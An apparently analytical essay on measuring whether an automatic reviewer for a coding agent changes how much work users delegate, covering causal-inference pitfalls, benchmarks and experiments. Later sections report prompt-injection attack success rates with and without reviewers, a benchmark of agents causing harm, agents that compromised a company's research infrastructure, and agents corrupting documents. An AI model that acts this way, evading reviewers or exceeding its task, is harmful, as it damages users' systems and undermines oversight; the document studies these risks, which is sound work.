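If the other treatment has the same effect everywhere, its weights cancel out and it doesn't bias the estimate. If its effect varies, the first treatment's coefficient picks up some of it. In the paper's simplest example, which matches Max and Pro in April, one group gets both treatments and another gets only the second. The regression estimates the first treatment's effect by subtracting the second group's change from the first group's, which works only if the second treatment had the same effect on both groups.

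In the invented example, a regression without the interaction term estimates the safeguard's effect at 6.5 points, halfway between its true effects of 6 and 7. Suppose Max users are heavier users with more to gain from a better model, so Opus 4.7 raises their delegation by 5 points more than on the other plans. Delegation on Max then rises by 18 points in April instead of 13. The safeguard's true effects are still 6 and 7 points, but the regression now estimates 9. It weights the model's effect by +½ for Max, −½ for Pro and 0 for Team, so it counts half of the extra 5 points as an effect of the safeguard.

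Adding the interaction term doesn't solve this. With the same figures, the regression gives 8 points for the safeguard under the old model and 2 for the interaction, when the true values are 6 and 1. Even the estimate for the old model is wrong, because the regression fits one set of effects to every plan and spreads Max's extra rise across those effects. Simply comparing Team with the other plans in March would still give 6.

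De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille find that an interaction term removes the contamination when there are only two periods and nobody has either treatment in the first one. The auto mode calendar meets neither condition, because it has more than two periods and Team already had the safeguard in April. They also reanalysed a study of two US regulations on daycare centres, one on directors' schooling and one on staff numbers, and found that adding the interaction made the contamination weights larger. The largest possible bias in the estimated effect of the schooling rule was also almost five times as large with the staffing rule as a control as without it. Adding every model release to the regression as a control could therefore increase the possible bias.

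Their alternative is to use only clean comparisons. To measure the safeguard's effect, the analyst compares users who gain the safeguard while keeping the same model with users who started with the same model and safeguard status and had no change in either. The March launch on Team meets this standard, with Max and Pro as the comparison group. Max in April doesn't, because the model and the safeguard changed at the same time.

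Pro in May is a harder case. By then Team and Max already had auto mode, so neither could show what would have happened without it. The paper describes a second version of the method that compares Pro with users who had auto mode throughout, on the same model. It estimates how much difference auto mode would have made to Pro users just before they got it. This requires assuming that, if Pro users had had auto mode all along, their delegation would have changed over those weeks as much as Team's and Max's did. That is doubtful for Max, whose users had had auto mode for only a month and may still have been getting used to it. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of these methods, notes that some estimators for several treatments allow effects to build up over time. These estimators still need a suitable comparison group,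 and they can't make up for one missing from Anthropic's release schedule.

Clean comparisons also leave out data. In the daycare study, only a few of the states that changed a rule had a valid match, so the result was less precise and applied to fewer places. An analyst studying auto mode would mainly have data from Team users in March.

### Testing the method on dates with no new safeguard

An analyst can test whether Max and Pro users respond differently to a new model by looking at dates when only the model changed. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, before auto mode existed. The analyst could treat each date as if Max had gained a safeguard then, and run the same comparison with Pro. The true effect of this imagined safeguard is zero, so any gap comes from something else.

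Suppose delegation rose by 8 points on Max and 4 on Pro after Opus 4.6 came out. That 4-point gap can't be due to auto mode. If the plans differed by the same amount in April, only 3 of the 7 points in the invented example would be due to the safeguard. Subtracting the 4 points is reasonable only if the gap between the plans is fairly stable, so it would help to check both dates. The analyst would also have to confirm that both plans got the model on the same day.

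Later releases are less useful for this. Opus 4.8 came out too soon after Pro got auto mode, and Sonnet 5 may have changed the reviewer as well as the agent. When Opus 5 came out, all three plans already had the auto mode safeguard, so data from before 7 August could be used to test whether a new model changes usage in the same way on each plan.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille propose a similar test for a period when nothing changes. Here that would mean checking whether delegation on Team was already rising faster than on Max and Pro before 24 March. A small gap in either test is reassuring only if the data were good enough to reveal a large gap.

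### What studies of coding tools have separated

No published study applies this design to an agent safeguard, but economists have used related methods to study AI coding tools themselves. The largest such study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), combines public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on AI use. It covers more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone.

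The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with another who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier, then compared how the two developers' output changed. Commits, which are saved batches of code changes, rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers also had agents working alongside them, and 180% once they added the more independent agents. Software releases rose by only about 30%.

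Comparing adopters with people from a year earlier avoids a comparison group that includes people secretly using AI. It would be a poor choice for studying a safeguard, because last year's users had older models, and the effect of every model released since would be counted as part of the safeguard's effect.

Demirer and colleagues also try to separate the effect of better models from that of users' growing experience. They take only developers who started using Claude Code in the three weeks after its release, so that everyone in the group has had it for about the same time on any given date. Claude Code's effect on these developers' commits fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. There was no such rise among people who adopted GitHub's autocomplete tool in mid-2022, whose model didn't change during the period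 studied. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the effect of agents grew more because of better models than because of experience.

The timing supports them, but it doesn't cleanly separate the effect of experience from the effect of new models and product changes, because users who all started together gain experience as those changes arrive. The only check on this is the autocomplete users, who used a much simpler tool and may have had less to learn.

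The study can't separate the effects of a safeguard from those of a model, because a developer who adopts Claude Code gets the model, the interface and the permission system together. It also measures output, so it doesn't show whether anyone approved the agent's actions. Separating the effects of the two kinds of agent was difficult too, because developers who adopted an independent agent also used agents that work alongside the developer about five times as much. The study attributed commits written by the independent agent to that agent and the rest to the other kind. If the independent agent freed up time for people to write more code themselves, this method would attribute that code to the wrong kind of agent.

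As a check, they ran the same analysis on GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features, and on Docker, a tool for packaging software. Commits more than doubled in the first week after people subscribed to GitHub Pro, then the effect faded. For Docker, the effect settled at about 23%. People seem to adopt a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work. They may likewise switch on auto mode because they have a long task to leave running, so a rise in delegation just afterwards would be weak evidence of the safeguard's effect. This is a reason to measure from the date a plan gained access rather than the date each person switched auto mode on.

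Suproteem Sarkar, of the University of Chicago, studied a change more like the one Anthropic made in August. The company behind Cursor, an AI programming tool, introduced an agent in November 2024 and made it the default way to generate code. Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had Cursor with 8 that didn't. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, weekly merged code changes rose by 39% relative to the comparison group after the agent became the default. Organisations reversed merged changes about as often as before. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that the share of bug fixes fell.

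Both groups were observed over the same months, so a general rise in software work wouldn't explain the difference unless it favoured Cursor's customers. But those customers also received any new models and features that Cursor released in that period, while the comparison group did not. The 39% therefore includes the effects of any such releases as well as the effect of the agent. The comparison group also had only eight organisations, so one or two unusual ones could change the result considerably. An analyst of auto mode can better separate its effect from that of new models, because people on different Anthropic plans can have the same model.

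Sarkar later worked with Cursor on a study of 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, a period that included the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi reports that weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Users first did more work of similar difficulty, then moved on to more complex tasks after four to six weeks. The reported rise appears to be a simple trend over time, so it can't show that the models caused the change.

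The delay before users catch up with a new model is still a problem when using the auto mode release dates. Pro users got auto mode in the week of 18 May, which falls between four and six weeks after Opus 4.7 came out (14 to 28 May). If they began giving the agent harder tasks that week, they might only have been catching up with what Opus 4.7 could do. Comparing them with Max users would rule out this explanation only if users on both plans took equally long to catch up.

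### August, when the default changed

The best opportunity to isolate the safeguard's effect came on 14 August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on Pro, Max and Team but left it optional for the time being on Enterprise, the API and cloud platforms. Opus 5 was already in use, so the change didn't coincide with a new model. An analyst could compare Pro, Max and Team users with Enterprise users before and after that date, including only those who used the same model throughout.

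This comparison would measure the effect of making auto mode the default, since anyone who wanted it could already switch it on. It covers only the newer models, so it can't show whether the effect differs between older and newer models.

A count of human approvals would again be a poor measure, because the program had stopped prompting for them. The tasks people gave the agent would be more informative. If people on the subscription plans began giving it more deployments and database changes than Enterprise users did, that would be a sign of risk compensation.

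Even this window has several flaws:

- **The price changed a week earlier.** On 7 August, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the tokens that the classifier used, while Enterprise and API customers still paid. The same plans got the price cut and the new default, so the comparison can't separate the two. The period before the change should end on 6 August.
- **The announcement may have changed people's minds.** Anthropic announced the new default on 7 August and published test results in which auto mode did better than human reviewers. Some users may have handed over riskier work because they read this, including people on Enterprise.
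- **Many users were exempt.** People who had set their own default kept it, although some saw a one-time offer to switch. If an administrator had fixed the default, nothing changed.
- **The comparison group was partly using auto mode already.** Enterprise administrators could make it their own default. Garner Health, for example, had done so for all 550 of its employees.
- **Some people may still have been adjusting to Opus 5.** According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, it led benchmarks of office work done by agents, so there was probably a good deal for users to discover. A delay of four to six weeks could easily run past 14 August.

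The exemptions make the average effect smaller than the effect on the people whose default changed. Suppose the share of sessions with a consequential task rises by 3 points more on the subscription plans than on Enterprise, and 60% of subscribers had no default of their own. If exempt users didn't respond, the effect on the others was 3 / 0.6, or 5 points. But exempt users also got the price cut and the announcement, so some of them probably responded.

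The Team plan could provide a second comparison. Some companies on it had fixed manual mode as the default for all their staff, so their developers stayed in manual mode on 14 August while developers at other companies moved to auto mode. Both groups got the same price cut and could use the same models. Individual developers hadn't chosen the setting, but their employers had, and a company that insists on manual approval is probably more cautious in other ways.

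The start date varied between users because Anthropic's new default required version 2.1.228 of Claude Code on Mac and Linux, and version 2.1.233 on Windows. Anyone who hadn't updated stayed in manual mode. If the Windows version came out after 14 August, Mac users would have had the new default for a short period before Windows users on the same plan did. People who update promptly may be keener users, so it would be better to group people by operating system than by installed version.

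When telemetry is switched off, Claude Code doesn't fetch some of Anthropic's remote settings. Before version 2.1.302, this could cause automated runs to start in auto mode when nobody had chosen it. The same could happen on third-party cloud platforms, which are part of the comparison group. Anthropic presumably also has fewer records of people who turn telemetry off, so the analyst may not be able to count them. It would be safest to use only interactive sessions that fetched the settings normally.

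Enterprise users can serve as a comparison group only until they get the same default. Anthropic planned this for the month after the August announcement, and from version 2.1.283 auto mode was the default on every plan and cloud platform. Before then, version 2.1.247 added a button to some approval requests that both approved the action and switched to auto mode, which would have moved some of the comparison group into auto mode.

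The later switch on Enterprise could serve as a second test, with the subscription plans as the comparison. Those plans would have had the default for some time by then, so the test requires that their users' response to it had settled. The reviewer also changed shortly before the Enterprise default did, when Anthropic's servers took over reviewing in interactive Enterprise sessions from version 2.1.278. The subscription plans had begun that move with version 2.1.271.

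Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, never got the new default. They still start in manual mode, though their staff can switch to auto mode, so they could serve as a comparison group long after Enterprise switched to the new default. But people who handle medical records have unusual reasons to be careful, so the analyst would first have to check that their delegation had been rising at the same pace as everyone else's before August.

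## Adjusting for how often the agent succeeds

When a new model reaches everyone on the same day, few people stay on the old one for comparison. An analyst can still try to remove the model's contribution by holding constant the success rate, which is the share of attempted tasks that the agent completes as the user wanted. If people delegate more only because the agent works better, this adjustment should make the rise in delegation disappear. Any rise that remains would then be due to the safeguard.

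Take the invented Max subscribers again, who left the agent alone in 30% of sessions before the April release and 40% after it. Suppose the success rate rose from 72% to 78% over the same weeks, and that in earlier months each extra point of success had gone with one extra point of delegation. Better performance would then account for 6 of the 10 points, and the analyst would credit the safeguard with the other 4. Written as a regression, this is

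delegation = a + b × safeguard + c × success rate + error

with c equal to 1 and b equal to 4 points. The calculation needs no comparison group, but it works only if the success rate is a fair measure of how good the model is.

### Harder tasks can hide a better model

The success rate also depends on what people ask the agent to do, and people ask for more when the agent improves. In this invented example, they give the new model a much larger share of hard tasks:

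| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Easy/hard mix | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 40% | 80/20 | 72% |
| New model | 90% | 55% | 50/50 | 72.5% |

The new model's success rate is 10 points higher on easy tasks and 15 points higher on hard ones, but the overall success rate rises by only half a point. An analyst who uses the overall rate attributes 0.5 points of the rise in delegation to the model and 9.5 to the safeguard.

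If users had kept to the 80/20 mix, the new model would have succeeded on 83% of tasks, a gain of 11 points. The same regression would then attribute more than the whole rise to the model and estimate the safeguard's effect at −1 point. Using the 50/50 mix for both models gives a gain of 12.5 points and a safeguard effect of −2.5 points. The estimate therefore depends far more on whether the analyst fixes the mix than on which mix they choose. Johnston and colleagues found a rise in eight-hour requests in Codex, which suggests that usage does shift in this direction.

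An analyst can reduce the problem by comparing success within bands of difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's own researchers use agents, groups tasks by how long they would take a person and uses a classifier to judge each outcome. Success generally rose between January and July in several bands. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports newer figures for tasks that agents completed without human help. Between March and October, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A move towards longer tasks can't explain increases within a band.

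A change in the type of task could explain some of the increase in success. OpenAI estimated success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If those rates applied to two-to-four-hour tasks in both months, a team that wrote only serving code in March could reach a 46% success rate by October just by moving 39% of its tasks to monitoring. OpenAI saw notable growth in the use of agents to monitor runs, but a shift that large seems unlikely, so the agents probably improved a good deal.

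The newer figures are also awkward as a control because they partly measure delegation, the very thing being adjusted. A task counts as completed without help only if nobody intervened, and whether someone intervenes depends partly on how much they trust the agent. If researchers stop intervening in tasks that the agent would have finished anyway, the figure rises with no change in the model.

The September analysis has a different weakness, because it leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 50 tasks in 100 succeed, 30 fail and 20 are unclear, the published success rate is 62.5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. A new model that tests its own work more often might leave fewer unclear cases, which alone would change the published rate.

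### The safeguard can change the success rate

A better model raises the success rate, which in turn increases delegation because people hand over more work to an agent that does it well. A safeguard increases delegation directly, because protection makes people feel safer. If these were the only effects, adjusting for success would remove the model's influence and leave the safeguard's.

Auto mode is a safeguard that can itself affect the success rate. Its classifier can block a step that the task needed. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also refuses an action if a server-side check fails, for example because it times out, instead of running the action unreviewed. Both would lower the success rate. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which might let it finish a task that would have stalled while the user was away, or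 might lead it to guess wrongly.

The difference is clearest in automated runs, where nobody is present to approve actions. In manual mode, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has set up a rule or something else to approve it. In auto mode, the classifier can approve the action and the run continues. The same model could therefore fail a task in manual mode and complete it in auto mode.

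Suppose auto mode raises the agent's success rate by 4 points, which raises delegation by 4 points. Auto mode also reassures users, which raises delegation by another 3 points. The total effect on delegation is 7 points, but an analyst who holds the success rate constant finds only 3. A company deciding whether to keep auto mode needs the total. The 3-point estimate might interest someone who wants to know whether people delegate more than the agent's performance explains.

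Even the 3 points would be hard to trust, because other things affect both success and delegation. People who write clear instructions, for instance, may also be more willing to leave the agent alone. In the next example, half of the tasks come from users with clear instructions, who leave 50% of their tasks unreviewed. The other half come from users with vague instructions, who leave 20% unreviewed. The safeguard raises the success rate by 20 points for both groups and doesn't change anyone's delegation.

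| Outcome | Safeguard | Tasks with clear instructions | Tasks with vague instructions | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | No | 60 | 20 | 42.5% |
| Succeeded | Yes | 80 | 40 | 40% |
| Failed | No | 40 | 80 | 30% |
| Failed | Yes | 20 | 60 | 27.5% |

Users leave 35% of all tasks unreviewed with or without the safeguard. But if the analyst compares successful and failed tasks separately, the safeguard seems to reduce delegation by 2.5 points. People who make vague requests seldom delegate, and with the safeguard more of their requests succeed, so they make up a larger share of the successful group. They also make up a larger share of the failed group, because few clear requests still fail.

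The false effect would disappear if the analyst could also adjust for how clearly each person writes instructions. Usage data don't include this trait, and probably lack several others like it. Adjusting for something the safeguard changed can therefore create a bias that a simple before-and-after comparison wouldn't have.

Delegation can also affect success. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. Some of those tasks would presumably have failed if the researchers had left the agent alone. A team that delegates more may therefore have a lower success rate, and an analyst who treated success only as a cause of delegation would misread the relationship.

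### An agent can finish more tasks and do more harm

The earlier calculation of when a review is worth its cost uses q, the probability that the agent attempts a harmful action, but not the agent's success rate. Suppose a new model raises the success rate from 70% to 85%, partly because it is more persistent when blocked, and this persistence also raises q from 1% to 1.5%. If there is no safeguard and a $2 review catches half of the harmful actions, the largest stake worth leaving unreviewed falls from $400 to about $267. Users therefore have reason to check this agent more, even though it succeeds more often.

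Controlling for the success rate would treat any extra delegation to this agent as a reasonable response to better performance. A higher success rate is a good reason to give the agent more tasks, and it is also a reason to review its work less if the review is mainly meant to catch ordinary mistakes. But it isn't evidence that the agent has become less likely to delete the wrong database.

Serious harm can occur while success rates are rising. OpenAI's success rates rose between January and July 2026, and on 20 July the company shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. This doesn't show that harm per task had gone up, because use of agents was also growing quickly. Before June, agents put in less effort than humans did, but by mid-August they were putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for each workday of human labour. More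 work makes an incident more likely even if each task is as safe as before.

A task can also look finished when the agent has damaged something else. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), a Microsoft study, tested 19 models on simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation. Even the best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) corrupted an average of 25% of the documents' content. Newer models may do better. But if a user asks for a new column in a spreadsheet, gets it and leaves satisfied, the task would probably count as a success even if the agent had corrupted other columns.

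An analyst would therefore need a separate measure of how often the agent attempts harm, and the success rate can't stand in for it.

### What Anthropic's task controls did

Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report shows how this kind of adjustment works in practice, although it examined users' experience, not a safeguard. The researchers wanted to know whether people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier got better results than newer users. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. They then ran the comparison three times:

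| Comparison | Advantage of longer-standing users |
|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 percentage points |
| Within the same kind of task | About 3 points |
| The same, also adjusting for model, type of use and country | About 4 points |

The second comparison deals with the problem in the easy-and-hard example. It groups requests by standard descriptions of occupational tasks and by narrower categories of similar requests, such as financial analysis and valuation of specific companies. It then compares longer-standing users only with newer users whose requests fall in the same group. The advantage falls by about 2 points, so part of the original gap seems to come from longer-standing users bringing tasks that Claude is more likely to complete.

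The estimate rises again with the extra controls in the third comparison, possibly because longer-standing users had slightly less favourable combinations of model, use and country. The increase is too small to draw much from.

Some selection remains in all three. Requests grouped as similar still vary in difficulty, since a financial analysis might be a one-page summary or a full model of a merger. Users who got poor results are also more likely to have left. Suppose half of new users succeed 75% of the time and half 55%, for an average of 65%. If half of the less successful users give up within six months, the average among those who remain is about 68%, although nobody has improved. This rise of about three percentage points is roughly the size of the advantage Anthropic found within tasks.

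Anthropic acknowledges this survivorship problem and the possibility that early adopters were more technical. It argues that the controls rule out simple explanations, such as long-time users bringing different kinds of tasks. This seems mostly right for tasks, but controlling for the task doesn't correct for the users who left. To do that, the researchers would have to follow the same users from the day they signed up.

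A similar regression could estimate the effect of a safeguard, with delegation as the outcome and access to auto mode in place of six months' experience. If a release perfectly bundled the safeguard with a new model, controlling for the model would not help, because the model and safeguard variables would be identical.

Controlling for task type could hide an effect of the safeguard, because people may choose different tasks once they have it. Suppose that before auto mode, 5 of every 100 tasks people give the agent are database changes, and they leave 20% of these unreviewed. With auto mode, they hand over database changes they used to make by hand, so the number rises to 15, and they still leave 20% unreviewed. A comparison within database changes shows no effect. But the number of unreviewed database changes has tripled, from 1 to 3 in every 100 tasks, and this may be the risk compensation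 the analyst was looking for.

### Scores on a fixed set of tasks

One way around some of these problems is to measure the model on tasks that users didn't choose. METR gives each model the same set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks first, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve for the probability of success, p, against the time t that the task takes a person. The curve can be written as

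p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, and METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks.

The horizon doesn't depend on which tasks customers attempt or which permission mode they use, so neither the easy-and-hard problem nor the safeguard can distort it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon, the length of task that leading models can complete, doubled every four months on METR's original chart. METR added much longer tasks in November, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly but getting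 harder to measure.

But every user of a model gets the same score, and it changes on the day the new model arrives. In a bundled release, knowing the score adds nothing to knowing which model is in use. To use the score, the analyst has to estimate from earlier releases how much delegation usually rises with capability. Suppose delegation rose by about 3 points per doubling of the horizon across three earlier releases that had no new safeguard, and the model in the April release doubles the horizon again. The model would account for 3 of the 10 points and the safeguard for 7. With only three earlier releases, the true figure per doubling might be 1 or 5, so the safeguard's effect might be anywhere from 5 to 9 points. Peltzman's projection of road deaths had the same weakness.

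A recent model may not have a score. After an update in May 2026, METR listed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the models in the two April releases, among the recent models without a published time horizon. METR also warned that its task set at the time gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. It would be wrong to assume that every doubling has the same effect on users for models with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes. Current models have far longer horizons, so this matters mostly when the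 projection uses old releases.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the results depend on the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A control for capability uses only the ratio between the old model's horizon and the new one's, so an error that moved every model's horizon by the same factor wouldn't matter, but one that affected some models more than others would distort the control.

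### Why benchmark gains and users' experience differ

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, while most paid work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with the code and other people's opinions. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR researchers judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

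The November results also differ by type of work. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may be partly because developers train models heavily on problems with checkable answers. A programmer who mostly fixes failing tests might notice a large improvement from a new release, while a research manager might notice very little.

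Two people with similar work can also have quite different experiences of the same model. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it was expected to succeed half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its reliability varied widely among tasks of roughly that length. It always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone whose tasks were all in the first group would have had good reason to stop checking for failure, while someone with tasks in the second would have given up on the agent.

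*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside the companies. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because he had to convert scores on a general capabilities index into METR's horizons, and because it is hard to allow for requests that nobody could have completed. But a large gap fits what METR found on messier work.

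If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would do little harm to a capability control, because both models' horizons would be 33 times too long and their ratio would still be right. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If so, benchmarks overstate the improvement that users see, and the analyst would credit the model with too much of the rise in delegation and the safeguard with too little.

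### Replaying tasks and using past success

A company could close much of this gap by building the fixed task set from its customers' own work. With their permission, it could store a sample of requests, each with a copy of the project as it stood at the time, then run each model version on all of them. The agent might act differently on each attempt, so the company would have to run every task several times, as METR does.

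Replay could also separate the safeguard's effect on success from the model's. The company could run the same tasks on the old and new models, with and without the automatic reviewer. If the reviewer works with the old model, this would fill all four cells of the earlier table with success rates. Those rates could serve as the capability measure for an adjustment, but the company would still need to observe real users to learn how much they choose to delegate in each case.

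The measured gain depends on which stored tasks the company replays. Requests from before the release reflect what people thought the old model could do, while requests from after it include harder work. In the easy-and-hard example, replaying the old mix gives a gain of 11 points and replaying the new mix gives 12.5, so it would be sensible to do both. Tasks that depended on a live website or a conversation with the user are difficult to replay. If the company leaves them out, the sample starts to resemble METR's clean tasks again.

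Another possible control is each user's own success rate over, say, the previous four weeks. This rate reflects the work that the person does, and this week's delegation can't have affected it. But a rate measured before a bundled release describes the old model, and one measured afterwards already includes the safeguard's effect on success.

Past success is more useful when users get the new model before the safeguard. Any Pro users who had Opus 4.7 from 16 April went about a month without auto mode, so their success in those weeks reflects the new model alone. An analyst could then compare how much users with similar success rates changed their delegation once they got auto mode in May.

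Each user's measured success rate is also noisy. For a user with 20 tasks and a true rate of 70%, chance gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If users' true rates also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, only half of the variance in the measured rates reflects real differences between users. Adjusting for the measured rate would then remove only about half of the influence of past success, and the rest could still look like an effect of the safeguard.

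### When people misjudge how much AI helps

All of these controls measure how well the agent performs, but people decide what to delegate based on how well they think it performs. METR found a large difference between the two in an early 2025 experiment. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

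Those tools are long out of date, so the 19% doesn't describe current agents, but the gap between belief and measurement still matters when adjusting for success. If people's trust in a new model rises more than its results justify, delegation will rise more than the measured improvement predicts. The regression would attribute the extra delegation to the safeguard, even though misplaced trust in the model caused it.

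METR (2026) reports that METR's second experiment, started in August 2025, had a selection problem. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for ten developers returning from the original experiment (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to take part. It now describes the results as only very weak evidence of how much AI helps.

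The missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most. Usage data has a related problem, because the success rate covers only the tasks people chose to give the agent, which depends on what they expect it can do. METR is considering giving developers fixed tasks instead, to do with or without AI. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. METR expects this to reduce bias in which tasks are included but increase bias in which developers take part, because people who rely on AI would have even more reason not to join.

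To adjust for what users believe, a company would have to survey them, for instance by asking how often they expect the agent to get each of several typical tasks right. The best time to ask would be after the new model arrives but before the safeguard does, because users who feel reassured by the automatic reviewer may also rate the model higher.

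## Experiments and harm records on whether the added trust is warranted

A survey can show how reliable users think an agent is, but not whether they are right. An experiment can help answer that because researchers can vary the model and the safeguard separately.

### One safeguard, several models

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran a test of this kind, commissioned by Anthropic, on prompt injection, in which attackers plant hidden instructions. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each on recent Claude models and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both with an automatic reviewer and with almost no checks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

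| Model | Bypass mode or Full Access | Auto mode or Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 (average) | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by 13.2 percentage points, or more than two thirds. Auto mode could cut the rate for the Claude models by at most 0.09 points, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without it. If each of the three Claude models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. A run with a reviewer that stopped nothing would then still have had a roughly 13% chance of showing no successes. The test is therefore good evidence that these models resist this set of attacks, but very weak evidence about whether auto mode works.

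For the same reason, the gap between 0% and 5.83% doesn't show that auto mode is a better reviewer than Auto-review. The Claude models would have scored close to zero with any reviewer, and nobody ran GPT-5.6 Sol with auto mode. OpenAI has also updated Auto-review since the test.

The attacks were fixed in advance, after tuning against the older Opus 4.7. In its system card for Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security. The company's own browser tests used attackers who refined their methods, with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. They fill all four cells of the model-and-safeguard table, with attack success as the outcome:

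| | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |

Auto mode removes 31.4 points under the old model and 3.7 under the new one. The new model accounts for 27.8 points of the total 31.5-point fall if it is counted first, but only 0.08 if auto mode is counted first. The split depends on the order of counting, as it did in the earlier example, which used invented stakes rather than measurements.

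A newer or more capable model isn't always harder to attack. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time on Sonnet 5 and 29.7% of the time on Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. Researchers who know only that users received a better model can therefore infer little about how many attacks a safeguard still needs to block.

The share of attacks that a safeguard stops can also vary with the model. Anthropic tested the input scanners in auto mode, which are one part of it, on coding tasks. The scanners stopped 70% of otherwise successful attacks on Opus 4.8 (reducing the success rate from 7.03% to 2.09%) and 68% on Opus 5 (from 0.56% to 0.18%). The proportional reduction was almost the same for these two models, although the drop in percentage points was 13 times as large for Opus 4.8. On Mythos 5 the scanners stopped only 9%, but that figure is very uncertain because so few attacks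 succeeded.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 682 programming tasks in which an obvious way of doing the work causes harm. Most of the tasks had no attacker. With no approval step, the model GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 19.7% of tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 52.7%. Auto mode lowered the rate for GLM-5.3-Flash to 14.8%. The researchers didn't run DeepSeek-V3.2 with auto mode, so the effect of auto mode can't be compared between the two models.

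The fall in harm from 19.7% to 14.8% doesn't isolate the effect of auto mode. The run without approval used the benchmark's own program, while the auto mode run used Claude Code. The classifier also ran on an OpenAI model, which isn't what Anthropic's customers get. A better comparison replaced auto mode's classifier with the researchers' own reviewer, Caper, and kept everything else the same. Caper first runs each command in an isolated workspace and then judges the effects. With it, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

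### People and auto mode on the same commands

Whether delegation is warranted also depends on the human review it replaces. Anthropic tested human review in a study of 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved, replaced the text of one permission request. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

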